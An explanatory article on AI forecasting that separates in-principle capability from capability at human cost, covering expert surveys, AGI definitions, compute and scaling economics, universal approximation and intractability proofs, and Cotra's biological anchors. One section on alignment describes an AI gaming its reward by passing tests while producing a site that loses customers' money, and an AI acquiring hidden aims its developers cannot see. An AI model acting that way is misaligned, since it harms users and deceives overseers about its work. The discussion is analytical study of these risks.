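# Possible in principle versus affordable in practice in AI forecasting

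## What "AI can do this" may mean

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when machines will be able to do work that people do now, and how the economy, research and security will change once they can. Many of these forecasts start from the claim that a certain kind of system could do a task, such as writing software or running an experiment. That claim leaves out cost, but whether machines will be widely used for the task depends on what they cost to build and use, and on what the alternatives cost. The nearest alternative is usually a paid worker. Writers on AI often go from possibility to wide use without mentioning price, which is easy to do because "AI can do this" can describe both.

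Take one task, writing the software for a website that processes payments, from an empty folder to a working site. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), put it among 39 tasks in a survey that 2,778 AI researchers answered in October 2023. Someone who says that AI can build such a site may be making any of four claims:

- In-principle capability: some system of a given kind could build the site, given enough computing, data and time, with no limit on cost.
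- Capability at any cost: an existing system has built such a site, whatever its owner spent.
- Capability at human cost: a system builds the site for no more than a client would pay a developer for the same work.
- Adoption: firms use the system to build their payment sites in the ordinary course of business.

None of these meanings implies the one below it. Even a very simple program could, in principle, build a working payment site by writing out every possible text file, shortest first, and running each one against tests that only a working site passes. Given unlimited time, it would eventually find one. But a modest site of 10,000 characters, with about 100 possible characters in each place, is one of 10^20,000 possible texts, far more than any computer could ever try.

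Suppose instead that a laboratory's system does build the site after many failed attempts, and that the computing costs $600,000, while a developer would charge $6,000. The cost ratio, which is the cost of completing a task with AI divided by the cost of having a person do it, is then 100. The system can build the site, but no client would pay that much to have it build another.

A price below the developer's fee is not enough to bring in customers. A bank may want a person it can hold responsible for errors, and it may need years to rebuild its software around the new supplier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites studies of the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. The review also warns against relying on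 this analogy, since software spreads faster than electric motors. ChatGPT, for example, had 100 million users within two months.

A claim lower on the list usually implies the ones above it. A system that builds the site at human cost has built it at some cost, which shows that building it is possible. Adoption is an exception, because wide use is weak evidence that a machine matches a person's work or undercuts a person's wage. It shows only that customers find the bargain good enough. AI Impacts (2014), a research group that studies when advanced AI may arrive, points out that companies already pay more for some machines, such as microscopes, than for a person. Buyers may also accept something worse. In another of the group's examples, AI replaces every hairdresser with a slightly inferior haircut that costs very little.

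### Human-level at what price?

AI Impacts distinguished between matching humans at any cost and matching them at human cost while trying to define "human-level AI". The group asks whether an AI that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year is human-level, or whether it must also be "human-priced". Such an AI would cost 100,000 times as much as an employee who costs $100,000 a year. A government might run one if it cared enough about the purpose, but no employer would hire one.

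According to AI Impacts, "human-level" is commonly used in two senses. It may describe an AI that can reproduce what a human does at any cost and speed, or one that can replace a human, which means that it is as cheap and works in the same situations. Speed matters in the comparison because hourly prices alone are misleading. A system that rents for a web developer's hourly rate but takes ten times as many hours to build a site costs ten times as much and delivers the site late. AI Impacts considers both senses useful, since questions about the labour market call for the one that requires human-level cost, while some questions about danger do not.

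Katja Grace of AI Impacts used a term that specifies the cost. In *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, Grace (2015) wrote that AI that matches humans at any cost could plausibly arrive years before AI that does so at human cost, and should arguably be much less exciting economically. She added that people often imagine the two events coinciding, seemingly because they lack the concepts to separate them. She included "at least" because machine skills grow at uneven rates, so a system that has finally acquired every human skill will be far better than people at many of them, as computers already are at arithmetic. Grace did not insist on the term, and asked her readers whether the two senses should have different names.

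### Price in the common definitions

The surveys that Grace later led do include cost. Their central term is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents also read the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." The forecasts are therefore about when machines could do every task for less than human workers cost, whether or not anyone adopts them. The combined forecast from the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047.

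Summaries tend to omit the cost condition. The abstract of Grace and colleagues' paper describes machines "outperforming humans in every possible task", and Sarma and colleagues give the definition in nearly the same words. A reader who sees the year 2047 there will take it as the forecast for when machines can do this at any cost, but the survey question was about when they can do it cheaply. Sarma and colleagues also misdescribe a companion question, on the "full automation of labor", as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That question is only about whether machines *could* be built that do every occupation better and more cheaply, and it repeats the instruction to ignore adoption.

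It is hard to tell how much weight the respondents gave to "more cheaply". Their 50% date for full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later than for HLMI. Price cannot explain that gap, because both definitions include the same condition on price. They differ mainly in that full automation is defined by occupations and HLMI by tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but suggest it may be the framing of the questions. Answers that shift by decades with the framing are a poor measure of how long researchers expect AI to stay expensive.

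The same questionnaire used a looser standard for the payment site. It counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get an AI to do it within a year, should it choose to. This is capability in principle, with a limit on the development effort but not on what each site would cost afterwards. The researchers gave the site at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028, but that date is not directly comparable with 2047 because the two rest on different standards.

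Other surveys leave out price. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled experts in 2012 and 2013 about a high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey of the Swedish public, asked about computers or robots that perform all types of jobs "as well as humans". The AI Futures Project's survey *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines HLMI as AIs that are better than humans at every cognitive task, and the median date among forecasters who took part in 2025 was 2030. The gap between 2030 and 2047 may partly reflect a real difference of opinion between the two groups, but part of it must come from the questions, since the one behind the 2047 date requires physical work and a low price and the one behind the 2030 date requires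 neither.

The best-known definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) also leaves out price, though it sounds economic. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Economically valuable" describes only the work. On a natural reading, a system that operated on patients better than any surgeon, at a thousand times the fee, would outperform humans at valuable work. One can read "outperform" to include doing the job for less, but the charter does not state that requirement.

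OpenAI's contract with Microsoft needed a firmer definition because some of its terms depended on when AGI arrived. Willison (2026) traces the changes in wording in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. According to press reports from December 2024, the two companies had agreed that AGI would exist once OpenAI's systems were able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. AI Impacts' example of a mind that costs $10 billion a year would fail this test unless its services brought in more than that each year. The test sets a profit threshold but doesn't specify what the systems must be able to do, which is the opposite fault to the charter's definition. In October 2025 the companies handed verification to a panel of experts, and in April 2026 the clause appears to have lapsed.

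Definitions that have to trigger a decision inside a company sometimes specify a cost. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists levels of ability at which the company calls for stronger security. One level is a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team devoted to improving AI, "with approximately comparable all-inclusive costs", which is explicitly capability at human cost. Another level in the same table is a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development" well beyond historical rates. That level is defined by use and its results, and doesn't specify a cost.

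Some forecasters set the limit in computing power instead of money. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, define a "superhuman coder" as a system of which an AI company could run 30 copies for every research engineer it employs, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer, on 5% of the company's computing budget. That amounts to the output of 900 top engineers for each engineer on the staff, a far harder condition than costing no more than a human's wage. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is more lenient with its "top-human-expert-dominating AI". Such a system must be able to automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, but it only has to be able to do any tenth of those jobs at once, using half of the country's AI computing power. At that rate, doing the full 95% would take almost five times the country's AI computing power, so a system could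 meet the definition and still need too much computing power to replace most of the workers it surpasses.

Sarma and colleagues sort forecasts into three stages: a capability exists, organisations deploy it, and society changes. They observe that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on work until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different things. The scheme is useful, but it has no stage at which the capability becomes affordable, so a delay caused by price looks the same as one caused by habit or regulation.

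### Compute, training and running

The price of an AI's work is largely the price of calculation. Researchers call the amount of calculation *compute* and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. FLOPS usually means operations per second, the speed of a chip, though even specialists mix up the two terms. Multiplying a chip's speed by its running time gives the amount of compute. The largest training runs of 2025 probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, according to the blog Inside Privacy's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would need about 3,200 years to do that much calculation, while 30,000 such chips running at full speed would need 39 days.

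A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict how a text continues. It uses compute in two ways, training and running. *Training* sets the parameters. The model works through an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors. The developer pays for this once per model. *Running* the model, which engineers call inference, means using the finished parameters to do a task, and somebody pays for it every time.

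Models read and write text in *tokens*, which are short words or parts of longer ones, and companies commonly charge for access to a model by the token. A common rule of thumb is that running a model takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, and training it takes 6. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If that model then processes a million tokens to build a payment site, the work takes 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so training used as much compute as building thirty million such sites.

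The amount spent on building an AI system is a poor guide to the price of its work. Fortune (2024) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a talk at Stanford that he did not care whether the company burned $500 million or $50 billion a year on the way to AGI. A company that spends that much might end up with a model that builds websites for a few dollars each, or one whose websites cost more than any client can pay.

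The running cost of a task is also partly a choice. A model can write out long reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best, and both use more tokens. Developers call this inference-time compute scaling, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes its use as widespread. The same model may therefore fail to build the site with a budget of ten dollars and succeed with a thousand, so a claim that it "can" build the site is incomplete without a budget.

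More training compute generally makes a better model, and it does so with some regularity. Sarma and colleagues point to papers by Jared Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) for the evidence. These *scaling laws* relate compute to the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. In the simplest form

L = (C₀ / C)^α

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments. The returns diminish steeply when α is small. With α = 0.05, for illustration, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, the next tenfold increase takes 11% off what is left, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. The formula is about prediction errors only. It does not give the loss at which a model becomes able to build a payment site, and a small fall in loss may go with a large gain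 in usefulness, or with hardly any.

The constants hold for a given way of building and training models, and researchers keep finding better methods. *Algorithmic progress* is the resulting fall in the compute needed for a given level of performance. Forecasters often express it as an equivalent amount of extra training compute. The AI Futures Project credits this to Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines, which called the total "effective compute", meaning physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If new methods need a quarter of the old compute, a run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 4 × 10^25. Better methods can also cut running costs by letting a smaller model match a larger predecessor. A model with half the parameters uses half the FLOP per token, so a payment site that used $12,000 of computing now uses about $6,000, which is what the developer charges.

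## Arguments that a system could do it in principle

In-principle capability is the weakest of the four claims about the payment site. Some arguments for it start from human brains and the evolution that produced them. Others are theorems about what neural networks can compute. All of them ignore how much of at least one resource is needed, whether design effort, memory or computing time, and a forecast built on such an argument has to account for that amount.

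### Brains exist

The shortest argument has three premises. Human brains can do work such as building a payment site. Brains are physical objects that follow the same laws as other matter. If one arrangement of matter can do a kind of work, people could in principle build another that does it too. It follows that some machine could build a payment site.

Most doubts concern the third premise. The argument requires only that people could build something that does the same work as a brain. It need not be a digital computer or a copy of a brain, so the argument could hold even if, as some philosophers believe, a brain does things no digital computer can reproduce. To block the argument, a critic would have to find something about brains that prevents people from ever building an equivalent.

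The brain is also evidence about cost. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts, or 175 kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost $26 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Human-quality work is therefore physically possible at a tiny fraction of a human wage. But the argument sets no upper limit on the cost of design, because it doesn't show how hard it is to find an arrangement that works. Nor does it show whether computer chips can do the same work on anywhere near 20 watts.

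### Two theorems about neural networks

A neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models, passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and applies a fixed curve to the sum. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik and colleagues, proved versions of what mathematicians call the universal approximation theorem. Take any continuous function f on a closed, bounded domain and any permitted error ε, however small. Then there is a network with a single layer of N such units,

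g(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N),

whose output differs from f(x) by less than ε everywhere in the domain. Here σ is the fixed curve, and the a's, w's and b's are the adjustable numbers. The payment site fits the theorem well enough. One can write a client's request as a list of numbers and the finished code as another list, and if some rule leads from requests to good sites, a large enough network can match it.

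The theorem sets no limit on N. The most direct way to build such a network is to cut the domain into small cells and give each cell a few units. With ten divisions along each input, a function of two inputs has 100 cells and a function of 100 inputs has 10^100. Functions with a helpful structure need far fewer units, but the theorem gives no way to tell whether building websites is one of them. It also doesn't cover how to find the weights or how many examples that would take. Polynomials have the same approximation property, as Karl Weierstrass proved for functions of one variable in 1885, but nobody treats that as a reason to forecast that polynomials will be intelligent.

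The other theorem concerns the transformer, the network design that most language models use. Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved in 2019 that transformers are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation possible on a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an endless tape to write on. If some program can build payment sites, a transformer with the right weights would execute that program step by step.

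The proof relies heavily on an idealised transformer that can generate any number of steps and store numbers with unlimited precision. A real transformer stores each number in a few bits and can look back over only a limited stretch of text. The proof also builds the weights from an existing program, so it doesn't help with finding one. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by a simple rule, is also Turing-complete, but ordinary software would run very slowly on it.

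### The giant lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a sensible conversation without any thinking. Its builders write down every sensible conversation of a certain length in advance. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints the next line. Block judged that this machine has about as much intelligence as a toaster. His example is just as useful for thinking about the resources a system would need.

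A table covering every possible 1,000-character conversation written with 30 symbols would need 30^1,000 entries, or about 10^1,477. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so even if each atom could store one entry, the table would need about 10^1,397 universes. Yet the machine would do hardly any calculation, since it only reads up to 1,000 characters and looks up one line. The demands are all in storing and writing the entries. The brute-force search for a payment site, by contrast, has a short program and needs little memory, but would never finish.

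In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that some program could pass a conversation test of any fixed length, because a lookup table with a suitable reply at every point in every possible conversation of that length exists as a mathematical object. Anyone who predicts that machines will pass or fail such a test must therefore be making a claim about resources, namely whether a program of feasible size and speed can pass it.

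Any in-principle argument can be checked by asking whether it would support the lookup table equally well. Universal approximation would, since a network with a few units for every cell is a lookup table in another form. Turing-completeness would too, because a finite table is a finite program. So neither theorem shows whether there is a network that is practical to build and run. The argument from the brain passes the check because a brain is small enough to fit inside a skull.

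### Evolution as a search

Evolution seems to supply what the theorems lack, an example of a real search that ended in a compact system. Blind variation and selection produced human intelligence. Engineers can run variation and selection on computers and add foresight, so they should be able to produce human-level intelligence too. The argument shows that a search of this type can succeed, but it sets no limit on how much searching that would take.

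Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) examines how much computing power it would take to match the entire evolution of intelligence. According to the Alignment Forum entry *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, they argue that computers would need more than a century of Moore's law to reach that amount. Moore's law is the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, so a century of it is 50 doublings, or a factor of about 10^15.

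Simulating the evolution of nervous systems would take roughly 3 × 10^44 FLOP, about a billion billion times as much as the largest training runs of 2025. This estimate assumes that 10^25 neurons are alive at any moment, counting those of insects and other small animals, that simulating one neuron takes 1,000 operations a second, and that the search covers a billion years. A planned search could need much less computation, because evolution selected for offspring rather than intelligence. But a faithful repeat would need more, because it would also have to simulate the animals' bodies and surroundings.

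The estimate may also be too low because of a selection effect. Any beings who ask how intelligence arose will find that it arose on their own planet, however rare that is. If it arises on one suitable planet in a million, the expected computation needed to reproduce it is a million times what simulating one planet's history would take. Shulman and Bostrom therefore looked for evidence that this effect distorts less, such as abilities that evolved more than once. Octopuses and crows evolved fairly high intelligence separately from us, which suggests that reaching that level isn't a rare accident.

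Evolution is weaker evidence about the last stretch, from chimpanzee to human intelligence. *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes a model in which intelligence has an easy part, which ordinary selection can improve, and a hard part, which contains most of the complexity and arose by sheer luck. If that model is right, evolution's search took much more computation than the visible record of steady improvement suggests.

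### Writing the learning algorithm by hand

Developers don't need to repeat evolution if they can design what it produced by trial and error. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes (2021) expects them to design it, mainly for reasons of cost.

Byrnes starts from a program that learns to play Pac-Man. An inner algorithm chooses moves based on the screen, while an outer algorithm keeps adjusting the inner one to play better. In the evolution analogy, evolution is the outer algorithm and the brain is the inner one. Developers would then run an enormous outer search until it produced an AGI whose workings they did not understand. Byrnes prefers a different comparison, in which the human genome corresponds to the code programmers write, a person's lifetime of learning corresponds to training, and an adult's thinking corresponds to the trained model. Engineers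 take the place of evolution by writing the learning algorithm themselves.

His argument depends on the idea that automated search suits programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated to write by hand. A program that labels photographs is a good example, because it runs thousands of times a second and has to capture a lot of detail about what trucks look like. Learning algorithms are poorly suited to automated search, because they can occupy a supercomputer for weeks and work by fairly simple principles that people can discover.

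An outer search has to run its candidates to compare them. Byrnes expects that an early AGI would need at least weeks or months, and possibly more than a year, to build an understanding of the world from nothing. If each run took six months, a decade would allow 20 runs in sequence. Running thousands in parallel would test more candidates, but each one would add to the cost. Byrnes thinks that with feedback this slow, programmers would inspect every result and work out what to change, which is ordinary engineering.

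A search through a Turing-complete space can find any algorithm, but it will seldom find it in an efficient form. Byrnes gives the example of a network that mostly multiplies matrices. If the task requires sorting a list, the search may find a roundabout way to sort by matrix multiplication, although the chip can compare two numbers directly and very quickly. He expects such inefficiency to increase the computation needed by orders of magnitude. The system would need this extra computation each time it was used, in addition to the computation used for the search.

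So far the evidence supports him on cost. People designed the transformer and its training procedure, and no laboratory has come close to paying for a repeat of evolution. His claims about what training can produce are less well supported. He says his argument is weakest where training yields a model that already knows a great deal and can extend that knowledge by itself. Language models have moved in that direction since 2021. They can work through an unfamiliar problem over many pages of text without any change to their parameters, using methods that nobody wrote into them.

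Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its developers intend, and the choice between the two pictures affects which failure of alignment to expect. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay that rejects the evolution-based argument, sets it out in three steps: evolution resembles the loss function used to train a model; humans do not want to minimise that loss, since they use contraception, for instance; therefore AIs will not want to minimise theirs. On this view, an AI trained to build payment sites might end up with some unrelated aim that its developers did not choose and cannot see.

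In the development path that Byrnes thinks likely, programmers write the learning algorithm and also supply the reward, the signal that marks some outcomes as better than others. He expects them to begin with whatever reward is easy and obvious and to proceed by trial and error. The system might then learn to want what the reward measures instead of what the programmers intended. If the reward counts passed tests, for example, the system may learn to build a site that passes them but loses customers' money. Programmers can at least read and rewrite the reward, which nobody could do with an aim inside a black box. Byrnes still expects very hard problems with the system's learned goals on both paths, and says he has no idea which is easier.

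A related warning, the "sharp left turn", holds that evolution built a learner, the human brain, that soon improved far faster than evolution did, and that AI training will likewise produce something inside the model that improves faster than the training process. Pope (2023) rejects this inference in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The analogy holds only if training creates a new, much faster learner. If people have already written the fast learner, and training consists of running it, human evolution is not a precedent for a similar jump in AI capabilities. This objection does not address other reasons for expecting a jump.

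### A proof that learning is too expensive

These are all arguments that a system could do the work. On the other side, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", so that any AI built in the short run is at best a "decoy". Their theorem is about the computation needed to create such systems by learning from data, and they do not deny that cognition may be a form of computation.

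They define a problem called AI-by-Learning. A learner can draw samples from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation and what a person did in it. It must find a program A, no longer than a set limit, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of those that suit situation s, and n is the size of the problem. The program only has to beat random choice by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. It may also fail to do this most of the time. Because the standard is so low, a proof that meeting it is intractable looks very strong.

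The proof works by reduction. It shows that a fast method for one problem would also solve another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance. Its input is strings of bits, each labeled yes or no, with a promise that either a short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to tell which is true. A learner that succeeds on any distribution would solve this problem, because one could train it on the samples and check whether its program predicts labels better than a coin toss.

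The hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance comes from a 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara on NP-hardness. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as all of them. The theorem therefore depends on the assumption that no fast method, even one that uses random choices, solves every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe this, but it is slightly stronger than the conjecture that P ≠ NP, and nobody has proved either.

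The assumption about data is more vulnerable. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) points out that the meaning of D changes partway through the argument. D is the distribution of human situations and behaviour in the informal account, but in the proof it is any distribution that a program can sample quickly, including those in which the "behaviour" is the output of a cryptographic function designed to be unpredictable. The proof shows that no fast algorithm can learn every such distribution, which was already well known. It leaves open whether human behaviour is one of the hard ones.

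Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing "human-like behaviour" with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also imply that learning to label these photographs is intractable. Yet networks learned to do it in 2012, partly because their design suited natural images. A search that starts with the right bias can take little computation even when a search without that bias would be infeasible.

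This is a sound objection to the proof, and Guerzhoy claims no more than that. A better theorem might describe human behaviour precisely and show that it is hard to learn. Even then, the result would concern how the required computation grows as n increases without limit, while people face situations of limited size. The universal approximation theorem has a similar weakness. It covers every continuous function by allowing a network of any size, while van Rooij and colleagues limit the learner's time but require it to handle every distribution. Neither result shows what resources a system would need for a single task such as building payment sites.

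### From a theorem to a saving

Experts' beliefs about what is too hard to compute can also be wrong. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, includes a note written two years earlier on why people believed in certain limits. One was for 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and people believed that no method could lower the exponent largely because many had tried and failed. P ≠ NP has a further argument in its favour, since a fast method for one central problem would give fast methods for everything in NP.

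In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) broke the limit for 3SUM in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which presented a method that takes on the order of n^1.9992 steps. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, discovered the method. It converts 3SUM into a question about selected entries in the product of two long, thin tables of numbers. A known technique computes the whole product by breaking it into smaller and smaller pieces, and the new method skips the pieces that are not needed for the selected entries. Later that month, Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP about how slowly computers must solve certain logic puzzles. The assumption that van Rooij and colleagues need has not been refuted.

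The 3SUM result was a major theoretical advance because dozens of other problems had shared the supposed limit, but the saving is tiny. For a list of a billion numbers, n² is 10^18 steps, and n^1.9992 is about 9.84 × 10^17, or 1.6% fewer. These figures leave out constant factors, which standard running-time notation ignores, so a method that takes a million times n^1.9992 steps has the same exponent. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the constants in their method "enormous" and the method potentially impractical. If it needed just twice as many steps as the formula gives, it would be faster than the textbook method only on lists of more than 10^376 numbers.

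Better exponents followed within weeks. *Thin matrix products up to D ≤ N^0.172 and lossless reductions* (Majdoddin, 2026) reached 1.9945, which would cut the running time for a billion numbers by 11% if constants did not matter. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave a simpler method with an exponent of 1.965, which would cut it by about half on the same assumption. The paper also reports a computer-checked result near 1.921, which would cut it by four fifths. Constants still determine whether these methods are faster in practice. With a constant 100 times that of the textbook method, an algorithm with an exponent of 1.921 is faster only beyond about 10^25 numbers, and Chan and colleagues write that their own algorithm "may not be too practical".

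In whole-number multiplication, a negligible saving grew quickly but remained small. The classic bound for multiplying two n-digit numbers is n log n steps. Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, lists a first improvement by an AI agent that lowered the exponent of the logarithm from 1 by about 1.6 × 10^-55, too little to matter for any number a computer could store. By 11 October the reduction had reached 0.0015, which saves about half a percent of the steps for numbers a billion digits long, ignoring constant factors.

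## When training becomes affordable

Forecasters date a capability by estimating when somebody will be able to afford the compute it requires. The earliest forecasts of this kind relied on hardware alone. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations the brain performs per second and asked when computers would match it. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive by 2010, and in 1999 that it would arrive by 2040. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, used the same approach and predicted the late 2020s. But although a computer as fast as a brain is fast enough to run a program that thinks as well as a person, somebody has to produce that program first, which for neural networks means paying for training.

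The effective compute of a training run is the money spent, times the FLOP that a dollar buys, times the gain from better algorithms. Because the three multiply, their growth rates add up when they are written in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. This gives a simple formula for the date:

years to wait = G / (s + h + a)

To estimate how many years it will take for a system's training run to become affordable, divide the gap between the largest run so far and the run the system needs by the combined yearly growth of spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. All of these are measured in orders of magnitude. Suppose a model able to do all of a web developer's work needs a million times the effective compute of today's largest run, a gap of 6. If spending grows by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (2.5 times), FLOP per dollar by 0.1 and algorithmic efficiency by 0.5, the wait is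 6 years. If spending stays flat, the other two close the gap at 0.6 a year, and the wait is 10 years.

At these rates, a forecaster who gets the requirement wrong by a factor of a thousand is only three years out. Errors in the growth rate matter more, since halving the total rate doubles the wait. The formula also assumes that the rates last. Spending that grows by a factor of 2.5 a year goes from $1 billion to $300 billion, about 1% of the American economy, in a little over six years. If spending stopped growing there, a gap of 12 orders of magnitude would take nearly 16 years to close instead of 12.

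This formula gives the year when some project could afford to train the model. The buyer pays for training once, and compares the price with the amount it is prepared to risk, not with a developer's fee. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders treat the cost of running the model after training as a separate condition in their 2023 forecast.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, applied this reasoning in detail in a 2020 draft report on transformative AI (TAI), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. She asked when a project could obtain enough computation to train a "transformative model", one whose many copies would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, summarized her method in 2022.

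Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, so Cotra took the brain as proof that some amount is enough and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. She considered six answers, which she called anchors. Each estimates the training compute needed with the algorithms of 2020.

| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
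|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | The brain's computation per second | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | The brain's computation per second, and the number of bytes in the human genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The brain's computation per second | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The brain's computation per second | 10^37 | 20% |
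| Evolution | All computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six were far too low.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second performs about 10^24 in 32 years. Cotra's median is ten thousand times higher, partly because engineered products are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. Another reason is that a very low requirement would imply that some systems already trained by 2020, such as DeepMind's StarCraft player AlphaStar, had a good chance of being transformative, which they plainly weren't. The highest anchor, the evolution anchor, is the computation needed to repeat evolution's search. Cotra estimated it by assuming that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm.

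The three neural network anchors carry most of the weight. They start from the amount of computation a model does in a "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second. A person reads three or four words in that time, so a language model's subjective second is however long it takes to process three or four words. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would do about as much computation per subjective second as a brain, and would have as many parameters as is typical of a network that does that much. Scaling laws then gave the number of training examples for a model of that size. The last ingredient is the effective horizon length, which is how much data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. Multiplying these gives the requirement:

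training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × number of examples × subjective seconds per example

One sentence may be enough to show whether a change helped a model that answers yes-or-no questions, but it may take months of decisions to show this for a model that runs a company. As an illustration, training on 10^14 examples at 10^15 FLOP per subjective second takes 10^29 FLOP with a horizon of one second and 10^34 FLOP with a horizon of about a day. Cotra's short horizons run from one second to about 17 minutes, her medium ones to about 12 days and her long ones to about 32 years. She considered horizon length the largest uncertainty in the report.

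The anchors span 13 orders of magnitude, but the extremes have little effect on the middle of the distribution. Anchors below the medium-horizon network carry 30% of the total weight and those above it carry 40%, so the median requirement falls among the medium horizons with or without the evolution anchor.

Cotra forecast that "willingness to spend" on the most expensive training run would reach $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years up to a limit of 1% of the largest country's GDP. She expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, levelling off after a millionfold fall, and algorithmic progress to halve the amount of computation required every two to three years. In the formula, these three trends contribute roughly 0.15, 0.12 and 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, or 0.4 in total. They gave an 8% chance that the necessary computation would be affordable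 before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra adopted 2050 as her own median, and moved it to 2040 in 2022.

Some of her conclusions need fewer assumptions. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy, points out on his blog Cold Takes that if her growth rates hold, even the highest requirements she considered will probably become affordable this century. If they do hold, and compute is what AI lacks, the dispute over the anchors is about which decade to expect.

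### Does the brain fix the requirement?

Five of the six anchors depend on how much computation a human brain does, and estimates of that vary enormously. Joe Carlsmith reviewed them in a 2020 report, also for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* One approach is to count the signals passed between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 connections, each carries 0.1 to 1 signals per second, and a computer might need 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce each signal's effect. Multiplying these gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second would be enough to match what the brain does, and less than 10% likely that it would take more than 10^21.

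Estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a brain are much higher. In a 2008 report on brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating the electrical behaviour inside each neuron would take 10^22 FLOP per second, or 10^25 if the cell's chemistry matters too. A machine can do a brain's work without imitating its cells, so these would be the relevant figures only if much of the brain's thinking turned out to depend on that fine detail.

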